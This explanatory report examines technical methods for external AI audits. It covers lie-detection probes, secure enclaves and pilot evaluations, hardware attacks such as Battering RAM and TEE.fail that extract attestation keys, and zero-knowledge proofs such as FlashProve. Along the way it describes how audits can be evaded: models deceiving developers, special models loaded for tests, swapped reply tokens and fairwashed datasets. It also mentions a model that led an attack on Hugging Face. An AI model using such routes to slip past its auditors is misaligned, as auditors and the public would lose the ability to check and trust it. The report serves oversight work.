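The third task used four real language models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". Each model was instructed to answer truthfully in some conversations and to deceive in others. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

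Reading the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 with it.

These figures allow a direct comparison between transcripts and access. With the largest probe, Goyal and colleagues report these average scores:

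| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 180 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

On Mistral, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and the probabilities of the words in each reply did as well as one with 180 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer. Mistral's developer could therefore withhold that layer and make up for it by giving the auditor the word probabilities and about 17 times as many transcripts. On Gemma, the auditor needed about 30 times as many. On Qwen, no amount of data tested came close to making up for the missing layer.

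The layer may be less useful in a real audit than these scores suggest. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data, and with full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and a reply counted as a lie if the model chose a different answer from its usual one. The probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral, and did worse with hidden layers than with word probabilities alone.

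Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. Although only the model was given that instruction, the instruction could have left traces in the model's hidden layers. A model that deceived its developers without being told to would have no such instruction for a probe to detect.

### What a company could offer instead

Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, because a fixed level of access may be more than one audit needs and too little for another. This would give companies and auditors more to negotiate over. For a fairness audit, a company could keep its model's internals secret and provide many more results, along with some protection against false answers. For a lie-detection audit, it could reveal one layer's values on agreed questions and keep the weights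 secret. The company would still run some risk, since even ordinary API access can help a rival imitate a model.

The experiments are too limited to set the terms of such a deal. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, and the auditors were neural networks that could not choose their next question based on the last answer. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources. The lie detectors also learned from thousands of replies that researchers had already labelled as honest or dishonest, data that an auditor of a new model would rarely have.

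The study also did not test most of the kinds of access that Casper and colleagues asked for. At its deepest level of access, the probe could read hidden layers but could not use gradients, train the model further or examine its training data. The finding that deeper layers add little for lie detection is therefore no reason to refuse those other kinds of access. The team that found the hidden objective in 2025 had the training data as well as the weights.

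Someone would also have to work out the rate of exchange for each model. The rate differed greatly even among four open models, so a rule based on Mistral could leave an auditor of Qwen with far too little access. Measuring it requires the full access that the company is trying to avoid giving. The company could take the measurement itself, but it would have an interest in finding that auditors need very little access. An embedded evaluator could do it instead and, without revealing the model's internal values, publish how much each kind of access improved the audit.

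## Secure enclaves: running an audit without handing over the model or the test

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses most of its value once the model has trained on them. If the auditor sends the questions through the company's API, the company can read them. If the company instead gives the auditor a copy of the weights, it risks exposing its most valuable trade secret. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code and processes data without letting the machine's owner see either. It could run the test on the model without revealing the questions to the company or the weights to the auditor.

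### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. In their definition, Pₘ is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and Rₘ is what it needs to learn from the evaluator. Pₑ and Rₑ are the evaluator's equivalents. A mutual privacy problem exists when

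Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

In other words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

A company has no direct use for the test questions, but it may want to confirm that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling the model securely. The simplest way is to watch what the evaluator does, but that reveals the questions.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Software in some Volkswagen cars detected an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues suspect that Volkswagen could not have done this without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI company would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

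Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' data, but an evaluator cannot easily verify that they keep to this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore held back their fully private questions when they tested OpenAI's o3 model. They used a "semi-private" set instead, accepting that those questions might leak.

Test questions often leak. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found signs that questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) reports that 26 AI benchmarks had a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity, or how well they stay useful over time. However, Trask and colleagues give no example of a company training on questions it received under a no-logging agreement, and they say such agreements have long kept test prompts confidential. An enclave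 would mainly let evaluators check a promise that companies seem to have kept. That check matters most when a leak would be dangerous in itself, as with questions about attacking computer networks.

Keeping the test secret also has drawbacks. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would give evaluators many of the same benefits without compromising their independence. A secret test is also harder for the public to criticise. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, but readers would then have to trust that body.

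### How an enclave works

Secure enclaves address two problems with running a program on someone else's computer. Even if files are encrypted on disk, the program normally has to decrypt them in memory to use them, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. A cloud provider could also run a different program from the one its customer requested and send back false results.

When an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes an enclave as a protected slice of the processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the device.

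The chip also records what the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the previous layer computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed report is called a remote attestation, which is unrelated to the company attestations in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

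Before sending anything secret, a user requests the report and supplies a random number for it to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains the enclave's fresh public key. If the report's hashes match the expected software, the user encrypts the data with that key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

A hash is useful only if someone knows which program produced it. Developers can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and the same hash. Users who cannot do this themselves can rely on someone who has, because a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted program.

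All this protects one customer from a cloud provider, but an audit involves two parties who share a machine and distrust each other. Trask and colleagues explain the extra step with the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers and outputs only the name of the richer person. They check that the enclave is running that program, and then send in their balances. Their privacy depends on having read the program, because an enclave would also run one that sent each balance to the other millionaire.

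### Whom a user still has to trust

According to Trask and colleagues, breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude, so users still have to trust that they won't. The chip maker controls the keys behind the certificates, and the lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. But those layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud provider to give one auditor a weakened version. A chip maker also has much less reason than an AI company to want an auditor's questions.

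Users also rely on the people who wrote the rest of the software. Meta uses enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The security company Trail of Bits found 28 issues in that system, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed its privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An enclave that two organisations set up for one audit would probably receive less scrutiny than a system that a large company built for a vast number of users.

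### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to turn an enclave's output into public evidence. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test, which consists of a program and a dataset.
2. A new enclave starts and publishes a remote attestation containing its public key. The auditor uploads the encrypted test, and the company uploads the encrypted model.
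3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system. Only one overall result comes out.
4. The enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result, and publishes it in a public log.
5. The company serves the model to users from another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

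The last step would let readers check whether the auditor tested the same model that people use, which METR's readers could not do for Claude Mythos 5.2. A user who received a harmful answer could also show a regulator that the audited model had produced it. Parts of this are already commercially available. Microsoft's Azure cloud service offers a language model inside an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions are approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

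The public log would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, because the enclave publishes the result without needing the company's consent. The design does not protect against someone who cuts the enclave's connection. Readers would also have to take the auditor's and the regulator's word that the secret test measures something useful.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat checks whether users' messages can provoke toxic replies. Memory was short, so they compressed the model by storing its weights at about 4 bits each. They compared it with the same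 compressed model on an ordinary processor and with a 16-bit version on a GPU:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure for the prototype is 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. At these speeds, one enclave would take 30 days to generate a 200-token answer to each of the 24,000 prompts in AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, while the GPU would take less than seven hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

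The enclave itself had little effect on the scores. Its MMLU result was 1.2 points below the ordinary processor's, a difference chance could easily produce on 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger gap between the enclave and the GPU to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

That gap may matter more for an audit than the cost. The design lets a company serve the full model after an audit of the compressed one, with a signed statement that the compressed model came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues regard the audit as a valid approximation. But if compression weakens dangerous abilities, a test for them could make the full model look safer than it is.

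### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, a program that lets organisations run calculations on data they will not share. OpenMined has run two pilots with AI companies and government institutes. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first pilot, which took place in 2024 and involved staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute).

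Both sides used stand-ins in 2024, so neither risked a real secret. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's test. The enclave used an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. Each side first supplied a fake version of its asset in the same format, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code.

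The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, but only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to loading the assets, running the evaluation and delivering the result. Participants found they had to deal with too much technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that marks a secure website. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the evaluator, which a company with a proprietary model would want to hide.

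*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the second pilot on August 27. In this pilot, both sides had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 and 2026 proposals for AI audits, tested the model with reserve prompts from AILuminate. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's evaluation ran on one H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

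In the millionaires' example, both parties read the whole program, but Google considers some of the code that runs Gemini a trade secret. Trask and colleagues planned for this with a form of redaction, in which the company shows the evaluator most of its code and hides the rest. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two grids of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, even without knowing what it computes.

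The pilot only partly achieved this. Gemini depended on Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not have all the code inspected or checked against the list. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system either, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement.

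Google therefore supplied the model, the machine, some of the hidden code and part of the proof that the machine was secure. If Google had made a determined effort to read the prompts, it might have succeeded. The enclave protects much better against accidents, such as a server logging prompts that later end up in training data, and accidents are probably more likely.

The enclave hid the questions from Google but not the fact that an audit was taking place, so it would not stop a dishonest company from loading a special model for it. Trask and colleagues do not describe a way for Gemini's users to check that they are getting the version AVERI tested, which the last step of Attestable Audits would allow.

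The public learned very little about Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI graded the responses itself and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a safety score. A single overall score would have revealed none of the prompts and practically nothing about the weights, so the need to protect them does not explain why no score was published.

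Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Standard terms and pre-approved code could reduce that time. They put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of the H100, and the model was the fastest and cheapest in its family. The largest models need many GPUs, and OpenMined warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software in its research on evaluations and to develop voluntary standards from the results.

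### Attacks on the memory

Two attacks published in 2025 weaken the claim that a cloud provider could not break an enclave on its own. In Battering RAM, researchers in Belgium and Britain placed a device costing about $50 between a processor and its memory. The device behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the processor's checks. It later redirects encrypted data to memory locations the attacker controls. The attack worked against both Intel and AMD enclaves on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory.

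TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, targets the newer DDR5 memory and costs less than $1,000. The memory encryption on these chips always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. The researchers could therefore record the traffic between processor and memory, recognise patterns and work out secret keys, including keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also showed how to use stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs.

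Intel and AMD reply that they did not design these enclaves to withstand someone who tampers with the hardware. Both attacks require physical access, and large cloud providers guard their data centres. This is a good answer to worries about outsiders or other customers, but a poor one for AVERI, because Google owned the data centre and was the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. Trask and colleagues write that a provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, but TEE.fail recovered keys from Intel's TDX, the enclave technology in the pilot's processor.

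An independent cloud provider would reduce the problem, since it would have little reason to attack either side, but the company would then have to place its weights in someone else's data centre. The 2024 pilot used Microsoft's cloud, but involved nothing secret. The chip designer's independence from the cloud provider also matters. Amazon both designs the Nitro system and runs the data centres, so it could attack the Attestable Audits prototype without colluding with another company.

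Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of two enclave technologies has an independent 5% chance of having been broken. Forging matching results requires breaking both, so the probability is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Stealing the weights or the questions requires breaking only one, so the probability is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

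Researchers are also working on evidence that requires less trust in a chip maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists recomputation, analogue sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, which need no trusted chip. Schnabl and colleagues say such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves for checking a model's answers.

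### Investigating through approved code

Both pilots ran prepared tests, but an investigator often decides what to examine next after seeing the last result. At OpenAI, for example, METR noticed a gap in the transcripts and asked for more than a thousand additional ones. In an enclave, each new kind of analysis needs new code, which both sides have to approve. At 27 minutes per approval, as in the 2024 pilot, 40 rounds would take 18 hours. A company would surely take longer to review code that touched its real weights.

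Both sides could instead approve a program that accepts any prompt and returns the model's answer, so the evaluator could ask follow-up questions privately, without approval for each one. This gives only black-box access. For white-box tests, a company could approve a set of standard tools in advance. The probe that Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies would suit an enclave well because it is a fixed program that outputs only a score, so the company would not have to show the auditor the model's hidden layers. Neither OpenMined pilot tried such a test.

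The two sides could also approve an AI agent that investigates the model inside the enclave and sends out only a report. The agent could choose each question based on the previous answer. But METR had to check samples of its analysis agents' work by hand, and an auditor who received only the report could not do that.

### What the results give away

An enclave cannot protect information that its approved output reveals. The amount of output sets a limit on the leak. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it carries at most

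log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits

of information. The compressed weights of Llama 3.1 8B occupy more than 30 billion bits, so the score reveals almost nothing about them.

Full answers reveal much more. Goyal and colleagues point out that ordinary API access is enough to extract training data or work out characteristics of a model. Bucknall and colleagues add that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal the size of its hidden layers. They suggest legal agreements to deter such extraction, and perhaps software that detects the systematic questioning it requires. A company can reduce the risk further by releasing only a score, as in Attestable Audits, but the auditor then cannot read the failed answers and judge how serious they are. AVERI's staff could make that judgment because they received Gemini's responses.

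Scores can also leak information about the test to the company. If a company submits many slightly different versions of a model and sees each score, it can keep the changes that raise the score, tuning the model to questions it has never read. An auditor can limit the number of runs or change the questions between them. MLCommons keeps reserve sets of AILuminate prompts to rotate in.

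## Zero-knowledge proofs: proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An AI company could use one to show that a secret model gave a particular answer. Anyone with an ordinary computer could check the proof, and the weights would stay secret. They would not have to trust a chip, as they would with an enclave's signed result. Researchers have extracted signing keys from the chips that sign those results.

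### Commitments

Before proving anything about a secret file, the company must publish a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to that exact file without revealing the contents. The simplest kind is a hash, which enclaves also use to identify software. Finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the company cannot later substitute other weights without being detected.

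A plain hash can give away a short or predictable secret. If the secret is a whole number from 1 to 100, anyone can hash all hundred possibilities and see which one matches. Appending a long random number to the secret before hashing prevents this.

Commitments take little computation and could be useful in audits even without proofs. METR could have published a commitment to each passage that Anthropic removed from the November assessment. If the passages ever became public, readers could confirm that nobody had altered them since. Until then, readers would learn nothing about the contents from the commitments.

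### Two balls and a colour-blind friend

A traditional example shows how someone can prove a fact without revealing the details. Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben holds up one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them.

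If the colours differ, Ana is always right. If they are the same, she can only guess, and the chance that she guesses correctly 20 times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

Cryptographers require such a proof to have three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can always prove a true statement, as Ana can if the colours differ. Soundness means a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the checker of a false one. Zero knowledge means the checker learns only that the statement is true. Ben already knew whether he had swapped the balls, so Ana's answers do not tell him which one is red.

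Ben is convinced because he tossed the coin himself. Someone who watched a recording could suspect that he and Ana had agreed on the swaps beforehand. An audit proof must also convince people who were not there, so modern systems replace the coin with a hash of the prover's commitments. The prover cannot predict the hash before making the commitments, and anyone can recompute it afterwards.

### Turning a calculation into a proof

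A language model produces each word through billions of additions, multiplications and roundings. To prove that it did them correctly, the company first records the intermediate values in an enormous table and writes rules that the entries must satisfy. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give such a rule for rounding a fraction a/c to the nearest whole number b:

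2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

To round 7/2, set a = 7 and c = 2, which gives 16 = 4b + r. The correct answer is b = 4, with r = 0. A company that claimed the answer was 3 would need r = 4, but the rule requires r to be less than 4.

The company cannot publish the table because it contains the weights. In many systems, the company instead encodes the columns as polynomials, which are formulas built from powers of a variable, and commits to those. If an entry breaks a rule, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker compares them at a point chosen at random from 2⁶⁴, the chance of missing the difference is at most about 1 in 18 trillion. The checker therefore needs only a few values from a huge calculation, and the company adds random numbers so that those values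 reveal nothing about the weights.

### The audit sequence

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a framework in which a company proves how a model performed on a test and can later face a challenge to prove that it is still using the same weights. The paper demonstrates the proofs on several kinds of model, including small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. An audit could proceed as follows:

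1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The auditor sends the test questions.
3. The company runs the test and returns the answers, with a proof that the committed model produced them. If the answers are sensitive, it could instead prove only the score.
4. After the model's release, users or the auditor pick some of its replies and ask the company to prove that they came from the committed model.

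The company commits to a model before it sees the auditor's questions, so it cannot train the model on them without the auditor detecting the change. Because the company runs the model on its own computers, it sees the questions during the audit, and the auditor needs new ones next time. An enclave can keep the questions secret so that the auditor can reuse them.

The company does not have to prove every reply in the last step. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of replies, and outsiders challenge 500 replies at random. The chance that they pick at least one from the cheaper model is

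1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. In this scheme, the AI company would have to give its reply before learning whether anyone would challenge it.

However, Godinot and colleagues point out that cryptographic audits typically need the provider's active cooperation. An auditor can question a public chatbot without permission, but only someone with the model's weights can produce the proofs.

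### ZkAudit and the training data

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues wanted a way to check how a company had trained its model, for example when a copyright holder suspects that the company used their work. The usual solution is an auditor whom both sides trust, but such auditors are expensive and hard to find.

The ZkAudit system has two parts. In the first, the company commits to every item in its training data. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the items in training, because a dishonest company could influence the result by choosing the order. The company then proves that it carried out each training step correctly and commits to the finished weights. In the second part, someone proposes a question that a program can answer from the data and weights, such as whether a certain image is in the training set. The company publishes the answer with a proof.

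The researchers tested ZkAudit on versions of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a small film recommender. An audit cost as little as $108 for image classification and $10 for recommendations, with little or no loss of accuracy. Proving a training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second.

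At that speed, nobody could prove the training of a large language model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference, the running of a finished model, because training takes a long time, often involves randomness and requires orders of magnitude more calculation.

ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic's October agreement with METR lets the company redact. The proof is also limited by what the audit program checks for. A program that looks for exact copies of a photograph will miss a cropped version, and the company could then give a valid proof that the program found nothing.

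### FlashProve

On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's researchers built with collaborators from institutions including EPFL and MIT. FlashProve covers inference only. The provider commits to a model and then proves that the model produced a given response. An evaluator could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one being served (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

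The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the amount of work needed for a proof depends on the smaller number. FlashProve creates its proofs in batches after the model has replied, and loads the weights a piece at a time so they don't all have to fit on one GPU.

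The main measurements come from Razzaq and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests or so |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
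| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

According to Constantin, the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token, though the two systems may have used different hardware.

Zero-knowledge proving still takes too much computation to use on every reply, since a company would need about 72 GPUs making proofs for each GPU answering users. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge auditing suits audits on demand, where people want evidence they can recheck without trusting anyone's hardware. It recommends proving only a sample when requests arrive in a continuous stream.

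Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow checking program in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one used in practice on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

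The program that produces the proofs has no formal verification. The risk falls mainly on the company, because a faulty proving program cannot make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could fail to hide the weights properly.

### What a 10,000-prompt test would cost

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the text that FlashProve processes. But *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, explains that under FlashProve's default policy each proof checks only one token, the model's most probable next token after the preceding text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

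The default is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. FlashProve processes 24 requests of up to 1,024 tokens in about 224 seconds, so 10,000 questions would take

10,000 / 24 ≈ 417 batches

417 × 224 seconds ≈ 26 hours

on one H100. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $78. The proofs would occupy 188 GB. Someone checking one proof at a time on a single thread would need 58 hours, but could finish in about two and a half by checking 24 at once, if the checks did not slow each other down.

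Longer answers are much more expensive to prove. If each answer had 200 tokens and the auditor wanted the default check on every token, the company would need two million proofs, which would take one GPU about seven months, cost about $16,000 and fill 38 terabytes. The optional policy needs only one proof per answer, which would bring the time back to roughly a day if the extra checks add little work. The looser standard would give a dishonest company some freedom to change the wording.

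An auditor could instead have the company commit to all its answers and then check one random token in each. This costs the same as the multiple-choice test. If the company had changed one token in each of 100 answers, the auditor's chance of catching at least one change would be

1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A company could change just the first token of an answer, from "Sure" to "Sorry", and the model might well refuse a request it would otherwise have fulfilled. It would therefore be sensible to check the first few tokens of every answer as well as randomly chosen tokens.

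According to Solberg, FlashProve cannot show an auditor that a company followed the usual procedure of choosing at random among likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Its limit of 1,024 tokens also rules out most tests of AI agents, whose transcripts can be thousands of times longer.

### Proving a slightly different model

Companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which computers round during the calculation. The result can change slightly with the order of the additions, and even a tiny change can sometimes alter the next word the model produces. Proof systems need arithmetic that always gives the same result, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

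Solberg reports that the whole-number version's most probable next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If the lower rate applied independently to each token of a reply, the two versions would write the same 20 tokens only about a quarter of the time. The two versions probably differ less often on a model's own replies, which tend to be more predictable than ordinary text.

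Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve therefore proves something about a model that users never use. A company that honestly ran its ordinary model might be unable to produce a proof for a reply, which makes it hard to complete the last step of the audit sequence. The company could serve the whole-number version to everyone, but would have to accept any loss of quality.

The difference may matter less for a test score. Solberg made whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Both scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems. A proved score for such a version could be a good estimate of the original's score, even if the two often word their answers differently. Solberg says FlashProve's developers ran no comparable tests.

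Sable proves whole replies, including the random choice of words, and handles up to 16,384 tokens, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a company using it would leak its secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Song's own system checks the floating-point calculation that the company actually ran. The company records the calculation and commits to the record, and the system then tests randomly chosen pieces of the record, allowing for normal rounding errors. By default, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. Song has demonstrated full proofs of this kind only on models far smaller than Maverick.

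### A valid proof of fairness

These improvements cannot fix a badly chosen test. Researchers have designed zero-knowledge proofs that a model treats groups of people equally. One system, Confidential-PROFITT, lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint without revealing the tree or the training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that such a check is vulnerable to forged data if the company chooses the dataset.

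Suppose a hiring tool selects 60% of men and 30% of women among real applicants. The company has to prove that the impact ratio for women is at least 0.8, and it may choose the people in the test (the numbers are invented):

| | Real applicants | Company's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 300 of 500 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Women selected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.5 | 1.0 |

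The company only has to include 60 of the 150 women whom the tool selected and 40 of those it rejected. It doesn't alter any of the tool's decisions, and the proof is valid, but it proves only that the committed model selects men and women equally in the committed dataset. A customer who reads "proven fair" will probably think the claim covers real applicants. Zero knowledge makes this fairwashing harder to detect, because nobody else can look at the dataset.

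An auditor can prevent this by choosing the people after the company has committed to the model. Another approach is to use the people the model actually assesses. In OATH, a system from *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the auditor receives commitments to customers' queries and the model's answers. The company then proves that the gap between groups in those queries is below a public limit, without showing the auditor the queries.

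OATH assumes that the company, its customers and the auditor do not collude. A company that could pose as its own customers would defeat the check. In the example, it could submit applications from 375 invented women whom it knew the tool would select. The tool would then have selected 525 of 875 women, or 60%, the same rate as for men. The proof cannot show that the applicants exist, so someone independent has to confirm it.

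### True calculations, false claims

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a result follows from a set of records, but not that the records are true or complete. Wirecard could have committed to its escrow records and proved, without naming any partner, that they added up to the balance in its accounts, even though the money was missing. Similarly, an AI company that commits to its computing logs cannot rewrite them later, but it could have left out an experiment before committing. A signed record from an independent cloud provider would be better evidence.

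A proof also cannot make up for a poor test. Some of New York's bias audits calculated impact ratios from random scores, and those ratios would be just as meaningless if a company proved it had calculated them correctly.

A commitment covers only the model the company chose to commit to. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was internal, so proving a test result for OpenAI's public models would have provided no evidence about it. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. To rule out unapproved models, however, a regulator would need a complete list of the chips and evidence of what each one was doing. Song's system, for example, proves that a company holds a valid record of a calculation, but not which GPU performed it.

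A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights, by giving it different hidden instructions or less time to reason. Song therefore includes the hidden instructions in the commitment along with the weights.

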